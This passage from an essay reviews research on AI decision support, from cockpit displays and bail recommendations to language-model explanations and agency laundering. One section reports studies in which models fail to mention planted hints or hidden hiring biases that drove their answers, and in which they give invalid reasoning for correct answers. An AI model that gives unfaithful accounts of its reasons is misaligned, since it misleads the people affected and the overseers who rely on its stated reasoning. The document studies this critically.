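Other designs avoid a contest between two finished answers. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people start with their own rationale and that AI extend it. Holmberg and colleagues object that even evaluative AI produces its evidence separately from the person's thinking, and they point to the "reflection machine", which only asks questions. If an AI system asked the director "What happens if the road floods first?", the director would have to find the answer, though someone or something would still have to choose the question.

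### AI as devil's advocate

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the known problems with this practice. The appointed person often doesn't disagree, may suffer socially for challenging powerful colleagues, and can't voice objections that others are keeping to themselves. An AI system avoids at least the social risk, because it has no career to protect.

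Lee and colleagues tested two versions of an AI that raises objections with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior". In one version, the AI posted its own counterarguments, which improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In the other, the junior member could also send objections privately, and the AI reworded them and posted them as its own. Junior members took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied, so hiding the source of an objection did not reliably protect the person who raised it. An earlier study of an AI devil's advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), quotes a junior member who felt less alone in disagreeing, and another who thought the AI wasn't worth the energy if the outcome stayed the same.

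The best evidence that such tools can improve decisions comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too early. It did not know which candidate was best. Groups with the AI chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it.

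Córdova and colleagues did not test the three interventions separately, so the devil's advocate may have contributed little. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. Still, the AI improved a group decision without having an answer to recommend, as supporters of this approach hope it can.

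An AI could also raise objections only for users who are likely to over-rely on it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave reasons against its own answer when a user's trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low. Among highly trusting users, over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. To copy this, an office would need to measure its staff's trust for each decision.

### How each kind of information entered doctors' reasoning

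Most of these experiments used members of the public and simple tasks with known answers. Sivaraman and colleagues studied specialists making decisions that often have no single right answer. They followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals, then asked 25 doctors in advanced training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis patients. The doctors had an AI screen for three of the four patients. The eight kinds of information on the screens influenced the doctors in different ways.

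| Information on the screen | What doctors did with it |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | No visible influence |
| Unusual features | Looked again at conflicting signs |
| Risk of a bad outcome | Grew more confident in a plan, or decided to gather more information |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Chose between plausible plans, or looked for an explanation |
| How often other doctors took an action | Felt reassured, or doubted a plan that few others had chosen |
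| Whether other doctors agreed on one action | Followed the consensus, or accepted that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a plan | Considered a plan they might have overlooked |
| A recommended plan | Accepted it if it fitted their own view, and otherwise adapted or rejected it |

The unusual features worked most like an objection. One screen flagged a patient's history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for other signs, concluded the problem had resolved, and decided the patient could tolerate more fluid. The warning led them to treat more aggressively, based on signs they had checked.

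Another case shows how much merely mentioning a treatment can influence doctors. One patient had probably received too much fluid, and every AI screen for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove it. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a screen considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the twelve went on to prescribe them. The comparison group is tiny, but the result suggests that choosing which objection to raise is a form of framing. At the hospital by the river, software that listed five dangers of moving patients and one danger of staying could sway the decision toward staying without making a false statement or a recommendation.

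Several doctors said they would want such prompts only after forming their own impression, or when a patient was not improving. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the AI led to better treatment, so the study is stronger evidence that doctors want what the fourth position proposes than that it would save patients.

### Talbert's safeguards

Talbert, who described the triage trap in military targeting, proposes three ways to slow people down at the points where judgement matters most:

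- *Separate finding from authorising.* The person who locates a target with AI should not be the one who approves the strike. Small units could use a short break or a second check instead.
- *Hide confidence until commitment.* The analyst sees the AI's recommendation but must record a judgement before seeing how confident the system is.
- *Require a one-sentence rationale.* Before authorising a strike, the decision-maker states why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If they can't, the authorisation pauses.

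The second rule is weaker than it may look because Talbert's analyst has already seen the recommended target, whereas people in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs answered before seeing any suggestion. The third rule tests whether someone can give a reason, not whether it is true. During the incident with the Chinese ship, an officer could have written "this ship is carrying nuclear components" in good faith. Asking what would prove the claim wrong would have pointed more directly to the manifest and the intercepted signals.

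Talbert concedes that separating the two jobs takes more people and time, that units under pressure will find workarounds, and that a required sentence can become a formality. Some of the rules may be impractical or harmful when missile defences have only seconds to respond. The safeguards also can't restore a target that the software filtered out, so Talbert also wants rules on showing competing hypotheses.

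The hardest problem is probably that people skip steps. More than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative AI group left some of the evidence unopened, even though they faced no emergency and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A tired targeting team has stronger reasons to hurry. Talbert would reserve mandatory delays for decisions with irreversible consequences and make questioning a target as easy as approving it. Talbert warns that approval becomes the default if it takes one click and a challenge takes five.

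## Whether a recommendation sways people more than information does

The strict position assumes that people resist a machine's mistakes better when it gives them information than when it tells them what to do. The permissive position assumes that people can reject a bad recommendation. People who would regulate influence doubt that information and recommendations differ enough in their effect to justify a rule based on the distinction. Experiments can test these assumptions by keeping the task the same and changing only what the machine tells people.

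Some researchers compare a finding with an instruction, such as "there is ice on the tail" with "raise the nose". Others compare evidence with an answer, such as "avocados are high in fat" with "the left-hand meal has more fat". Only the first comparison matches the line between analytical support and proposing, because the answer to a factual question is still analysis. But researchers tend to call both instructions and answers "recommendations", which makes their results look more alike than they are.

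### Pilots and ice

Human-factors engineers distinguish a *status display*, which describes the situation, from a *command display*, which tells the operator what to do. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared the two in a military simulation where people had to identify aircraft. Both helped when they were right, but wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong status information did.

The best-known test concerns ice on aircraft. Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and the remedies are roughly opposite. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but a tailplane stall generally requires them to pull the nose up and retract the flaps. A pilot who misdiagnoses the stall is therefore likely to make it worse.

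In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. The displays were right 70% of the time. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) reported how often the pilots stalled.

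| Help from the display | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

At 70% accuracy, the stall rates with a display average about 39%, so pilots would stall more often with this aid than without it. If the rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to stall no more often than they do without it.

The stall rates combine results from both displays, so they don't show how much worse the command display was. But Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information was particularly harmful with command displays, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. One likely reason is that a pilot who reads "tailplane ice" can compare it with how the aircraft is shaking before choosing a response, while a pilot who reads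 "pull up" has very little time to work out what diagnosis the instruction is based on.

The result is also a problem for the strict position, because pilots with a wrong status display did worse than pilots with no display. The status display didn't recommend an action, but in this task the diagnosis nearly determined what to do. The same was true of the report about the Chinese ship.

Bragg and colleagues thought a command display might be better in an emergency that requires an immediate response, even if it was sometimes wrong. They preferred status displays when the pilot has more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

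In a similar 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, eighteen people in a simulated command post matched enemy targets with friendly units. They used software that either supplied relevant information or suggested which unit should attack. When the software was usually right, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more if it made suggestions than if it only supplied information. When it was wrong more often, both kinds of help reduced accuracy. The advantage of information over recommendations may depend on how reliable people have found the software.

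### The lumberjack effect

Some human-factors researchers expect each increase in automation to make people perform better while the machine works and worse when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended it against critics in a 2020 paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main evidence was a meta-analysis some of them had published in 2014, which covered 18 experiments.

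The meta-analysis ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated, counting help with decisions as more automation than help with analysis. It then compared this order with how well people performed, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. Leaving aside ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse. Six of the experiments included both analysis systems and decision-selection systems.

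| Performance | All experiments | Experiments that crossed the line |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| After it failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failure when a machine starts choosing actions for them. They reasoned that people who choose for themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. Their finding is the strongest statistical support for drawing the line where the strict position does.

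The evidence is weaker than the figures suggest. The Kendall's τ of −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1. τ also measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so a slight but reliable drop with each increase in automation would still give a τ of −1. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

"Failure" also had a narrow meaning in these figures, which counted only cases where the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. That tests how much people depend on a machine, which matters to an army brigade whose network might go down, but not whether they would follow a wrong recommendation from a machine that seemed to be working normally.

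Results from experienced staff are less clear. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) observed licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews carried out test procedures using software with varying amounts of automation. More automation improved their awareness of the situation, and they did not handle failures any worse. In a separate response, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the meta-analysis's ranking method could support its conclusions.

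Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in the nuclear experiment was a valve that would not close. The software kept working, so it may have helped the crews deal with the valve. There were also few crews, which made a real difference harder to detect, and the crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. Wickens and colleagues nevertheless accept that it is an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies in complex workplaces, where most of the decisions in this debate are made.

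### What people learn along the way

How well people manage without an AI depends partly on what they learned while using it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn more when an AI gives them an explanation without an answer. Participants looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. The AI's explanations were short, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". Each nutrition fact came up in three questions, one before the AI helped, one with its help and one afterwards.

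The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who went from 50% to 70% correct had a gain of 0.4. A different formula applied when scores fell. The table's last column shows the gain on facts where the AI never helped and people learned only whether their answers were right.

| What the AI gave | People | Gain with AI help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI |
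|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Answer and explanation, after people gave their own answer | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three designs helped people while they were using the AI. Only the explanation without an answer led to significantly more learning than having no AI, and a repeat of that experiment with 300 people gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who already had the answer could skip the thinking that would have fixed the fact in their memory.

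Asking people to answer first did not help them learn, although Buçinca and colleagues had found that cognitive forcing designs like this reduced over-reliance. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who answer first may think harder about what they already know, then simply accept or reject the AI's answer. If so, the fourth position's advice to form a view before consulting AI could make people less likely to over-rely on it without improving their own judgement.

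The AI in these experiments was always right, so the results don't show whether people given only an explanation would catch more mistakes. The three designs were also tested in separate experiments, and green arrows in the explanation-only design drew attention to the explanation instead of the answer. People who enjoy hard thinking learned more from explanations alone, with a gain of 0.388 compared with 0.255 for others.

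The meal experiments compared evidence with answers to factual questions. Gajos and Mamykina also describe a navigation study by Dey and colleagues that comes closer to comparing findings with instructions. One group saw their position on a map, and another also saw arrows showing when to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but those without arrows learned more about the route and the area. This supports military writers' fear that officers will lose the ability to plan if machines always plan for them, though learning a route is much simpler than learning to command.

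### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Courts provide the best evidence from real decisions. Since 1976, Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The version that took effect in March 2011 scored each defendant from 0 to 24, with scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

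Before June 2011, judges saw a defendant's predicted risk but no recommendation. That month, they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). These were lenient recommendations to release the defendant without money bail.

The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Defendants just below the cut-off are much like defendants just above it, and judges saw scores for both. After June 2011, only those below it came with a recommendation. Judges may have treated lower scores more leniently anyway, so the comparison has to subtract any difference that existed before the change:

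effect = (difference across the cut-off after June 2011) − (difference before June 2011)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges were lenient in 40% of cases just below the cut-off and 38% of those just above it, and that these figures later rose to 55% and 39%. The difference grew from 2 points to 16, so the recommendation added 14 points, about a third of the original 40%. A general shift towards leniency would not explain this, because it would have raised both figures by similar amounts. A separate change that affected only defendants below the cut-off would be harder to rule out.

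*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A March 2024 draft put the increase at 50%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis. Both figures are large, given that the judges already had the score.

Albright thinks the recommendations may have worked by protecting judges from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger alone. If the state's system recommended release, the judge can share the blame with it. The 2024 draft calls this "reputational cover", and the 2025 version refers to reduced liability.

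A simple model shows how this could change a decision without changing anyone's view of the facts. Suppose a judge is lenient whenever

p · c < b

where p is the chance that the defendant will reoffend or fail to appear, c is the cost to the judge if that happens, and b is the benefit of leniency. If b is 1 and c is 10, the judge is lenient when the risk is below 10%. If a recommendation cuts c to 6, the limit rises to about 17%. A defendant with a 13% risk now goes home, although the judge still thinks that the risk is 13%.

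This differs from automation bias because the judge has not mistaken the machine's output for better evidence, so training judges to spot the algorithm's errors would do little to change it. A hospital director who privately favours staying put, but dreads the inquiry if the river floods, could welcome a machine's recommendation for the same reason. Albright's results are consistent with this explanation but don't show what the judges were thinking.

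The effect was not necessarily harmful. If judges had been jailing people mainly to protect themselves, a lenient recommendation that made them less afraid may have improved their decisions. Presumably a harsh recommendation would have the opposite effect, since a judge who ignored it would be easier to blame if something went wrong.

A 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, however, found that risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on statewide incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings are compatible with Albright's estimate, which applies to marginal cases. A recommendation can change many close decisions while barely changing the overall incarceration rate, especially if some judges ignore it.

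### Cadets at West Point

Researchers have much less evidence about soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same experiment in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, and all were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

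Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually gave an identification, which was wrong half the time. Participants could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

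The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting a correct AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

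The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled. They also changed their answers more often with a well-tested adviser (8.5% of rounds) than with one still in testing (4.6%), while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate with both (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group's willingness to switch differed significantly between AI and human advisers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results. However, the cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart. The public scored barely better than chance during practice, so they had more reason to accept help. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex and views on AI. But knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would be misled, which makes AI training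 a less convincing explanation. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The researchers also concluded that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. That conclusion is doubtful, because the AI was right in only about half of these rounds. If the cadets rejected good advice in 44% of all rounds, they would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct answers. In many of those rounds, the AI was probably agreeing with an answer the cadet had already got right, so there was nothing to change.

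Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether recommendations influence people more than information does, because every adviser gave an answer and no group received only evidence about the wings and tail. The answer was also a finding ("enemy aircraft") rather than a proposal such as "open fire". Advocates of the permissive position hope that trained people can reject a machine's mistakes, and the experiment supports this by suggesting that some groups are harder to mislead than others. But it tested only whether people followed wrong answers, not whether they could notice something the AI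 had missed.

### From displays to language models

A cockpit display shows one item in a fixed format, while a language model can give the facts, an answer and an argument for it in the same paragraph. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible than conventional automated advice. If so, the display experiments may underestimate how much both recommendations and information from a language model sway people.

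An experiment with doctors provides some support for this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered medical questions alone and with a language model's answers. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35.4% of the time.

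The sources that the model cited seemed to matter a great deal.

| Physicians' response | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

A citation is information, and doctors should take evidence seriously, but the supporting citations went with greater trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to say it did, so the figures don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. They do suggest that an answer's influence can depend heavily on the information around it, which makes it hard to say how much of that influence a ban on recommendations would remove.

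Other trials suggest that professionals don't always take good advice from a language model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. Reviews from 2026 found that language models improve doctors' diagnoses on average, but results vary widely between models and types of case.

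Advice can also be convincing without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), members of the public discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbots also shared more facts and gave their opinions more often. Yet donations did not differ between the groups. People may have firmer views about their own money than about an unfamiliar diagnosis, so a fluent model could have more influence over a doctor or an intelligence analyst.

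None of these results separates the effect of a language model's recommendation from the effect of its information. The icing and Kentucky studies did separate the two, but for older systems. The closest evidence comes from tests of evaluative AI, which mostly used simpler models and produced mixed results on whether withholding the prediction helps.

The separation would also be hard to maintain. A status display can't start giving instructions, but a chatbot can whenever a user asks, "So what would you do?" If the hospital director asks that after reading a summary of the flood data, the software has to either refuse or recommend something. An organisation that wanted only analysis would need to control every reply, including those that imply a recommendation without stating one.

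Better models may also increase automation bias. The icing displays were wrong 30% of the time, which gave pilots a reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate AI can lead to fewer bad decisions even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and people follow a fifth of its mistakes, which produces six bad decisions. If a better AI is wrong in only five cases and people follow it every time, they make five bad decisions, but the person with the final say no longer catches any of the AI's mistakes.

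## Whether AI-written reasons improve a decision or excuse it

Suppose the director of the hospital by the river chooses partial evacuation and has a language model write the letter to the families. The letter could give the director's *grounds*, the considerations that actually led to the choice, such as a fear that the sickest patients would die in an ambulance. It could explain the software's output, for example that partial evacuation moved to the top of the ranking when the flood forecast rose. Or it could give a *defence*, a case for the plan put together after the choice was made. All three would answer the question "Why partial evacuation?", and the families couldn't tell from the wording which one they had received.

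A defence of a decision can be honest. Lawyers write defences for clients every day, and the arguments may be sound. But a defence misleads people when they mistake it for the decision-maker's own reasons.

### What reasons are for

Many legal systems require courts and public bodies to give reasons for decisions that affect people, partly to discipline whoever decides. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they found a gap in the argument when they tried to set it out, and some then change their minds. A judge who leaves the writing to a language model loses this check, because the model can write reasons for almost any outcome. The judge could restore some of this check by reading the draft as critically as a lawyer reads an opponent's brief, but nothing forces a busy judge to do that.

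Reasons also make appeals possible. If a benefits office tells a claimant that it refused her because she has too much in a savings account, she can send proof that she closed the account. A machine-written letter can serve this purpose well if it states the real grounds. If the office actually refused her because of a high fraud score, she could disprove the stated reason and still lose.

Another purpose of giving reasons is to respect the person affected. Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that being morally responsible for an action means being accountable for it, and so being able to explain one's intentions and reasons in terms others can understand. An official who signs a machine-drafted explanation but can't answer a follow-up question hasn't accounted for the decision.

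### Explanations and wrong answers

An AI's reasons can also help before a decision, if they let people spot bad advice. Early results were discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were on three sets of problems. The pairs did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

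Language models explain themselves far more fluently than those systems did. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

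Each group had 25 people. One saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's *reasoning trace* (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The acceptance rates given below for wrong answers are calculated from the study's other figures.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
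|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their own figures are more favourable to explanations. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by about 5, so people's judgement improved slightly. *False trust*, the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

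People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments on both sides, which supports Miller's idea of giving evidence for and against each option. But each group saw only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53% and 47% could easily be due to chance.

The participants in that study had no way to check the answers. Explanations may be more useful when they point to something the reader can look up. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build a tool that gives explanations of this kind. A plaintiff wins a default judgment when the defendant takes no part in the case, and defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases. With nobody arguing the other side, the court's own checks are the main protection against mistakes.

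The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. When Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that the court had granted, they found that it should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%. Another check, for technical errors that called for an amended claim, found them in 32%.

For each requirement, the tool recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives a short explanation with quotations from the case file. Software first confirms that each quotation appears in the original documents. If the tool reports that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022, the reviewer sees the sentence containing that date and can open the page it came from.

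In a trial with 66 law students, those who used an AI tool finished 25.9% faster and were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across the legal requirements they assessed. On whether the plaintiff had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for students without the tool and 87% for the tool alone. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

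The trial had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Worledge and colleagues suspect that such tools help most when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. In that experiment, highlighting passages of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

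Pointing people to the right place does not guarantee a better decision, however. The doctors who gave up correct answers did so more often when the model's wrong answer came with a supporting citation. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can help people use AI more efficiently, but that some types increase over-reliance.

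### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

The quotation in a Los Angeles case file supports the tool's finding no matter how the model reached it. Other reasons are useful only if they are *faithful*, meaning they match what drove the output. A job applicant who reads that she lacked experience needs to know whether that was why she was rejected.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) put misleading hints into multiple-choice questions and gave them to 11 models in December 2025. One hint was "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B", where B was wrong. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

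The 20.7% figure overstates the problem because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and got the answer right, so there was less need to mention the hint. But models followed hints about a user's beliefs in 45.5% of trials and mentioned them in only 43.6%. An aide who types "the minister favours option B" into a chatbot is giving it this kind of hint, and the resulting memo might argue for B without mentioning the minister.

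Mehta also tried to make the models more open about hints. Telling them researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference, but telling them to look for and report hints raised the reporting rate to 100%. However, accuracy fell by 15.9 points, and the models seemed to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. That last figure may be too high, because Mehta's software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice". A model that wrote "I see no hints" would probably have been counted as reporting one.

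Models also leave out factors that influenced their answers in tasks more realistic than planted-hint tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on screening job candidates, loan applications and university applicants, and looked for factors that changed the decisions but did not appear in the stated reasoning. It found such hidden biases in hiring. A rejected candidate could receive a reasonable-sounding letter about qualifications that left out the factor that changed the decision.

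A model's reasoning can also be wrong when its answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on valid solutions to school maths problems. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The researchers caution that a model that writes invalid reasoning may still have done useful reasoning internally. A correct result with invalid reasons is still a problem for an appeal court, because the court has only the reasons to review.

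*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites two studies which found that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. It also cites research showing that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. If both findings hold, the steps a model writes out for a long tax calculation may deserve more trust than its explanation of why one hospital plan seems more humane than another.

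Human reasons aren't always faithful either. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which professional judges deciding an appeal were more likely than law students to favour a sympathetic defendant and less likely to follow the relevant precedent. In their 2016 version, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's personal characteristics. Language models given the case tended to follow the law and ignore how sympathetic the defendant was.

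A model might write reasons that match the law better than a judge's actual thinking does. That could be a reason to let the model decide the case, but it is a poor reason to let it write up the judge's decision, because any sympathy the judge had for the defendant would be even harder to detect.

### The ten-euro phone contract

European law now requires some explanations to describe accurately how a decision was made. The case behind this requirement began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as unable to afford it. When she asked how the system worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

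In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and is meant chiefly to let people contest automated decisions. A plausible account of a different procedure would not satisfy it. If CK's real profile differed from the favourable score she received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

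The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A company can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company might say, for instance, "The operator would have accepted you if you had lived at your present address for two years instead of one."

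A regulator can test a statement like that by changing the address history and running the assessment again, which isn't possible with a fluent paragraph about financial prudence. Being testable could also make such statements suitable for explaining decisions by language models, although an auditor would have to repeat each test many times because the same prompt can produce different answers.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from disclosure.

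The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not cover a decision an official makes after reading an AI's memo. But it can still apply when a human signs off on the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, notes that the Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling covers a credit score if another company "draws strongly" on it.

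### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use a system to avoid answering for what they do, a practice they call *agency laundering*. Their simplest example doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but fears its supporters. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will abolish it, and when people protest, she says the committee decided.

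Rubel and colleagues define the wrong by five conditions. Someone launders their agency when they:

1. are morally responsible for some matter;
2. give another person, process or system a part in causing what happens;
3. suggest that it has qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. obscure their own part in the outcome by doing so;
5. as a result, fail to account properly for what happened.

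Their clearest public example is Houston's school district, which used a company's software to estimate how much each teacher contributed to students' test results. The district removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective, either in each of the first three years or over the three years as a whole (the account is ambiguous). Teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores. According to Rubel and colleagues, a federal court agreed that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process.

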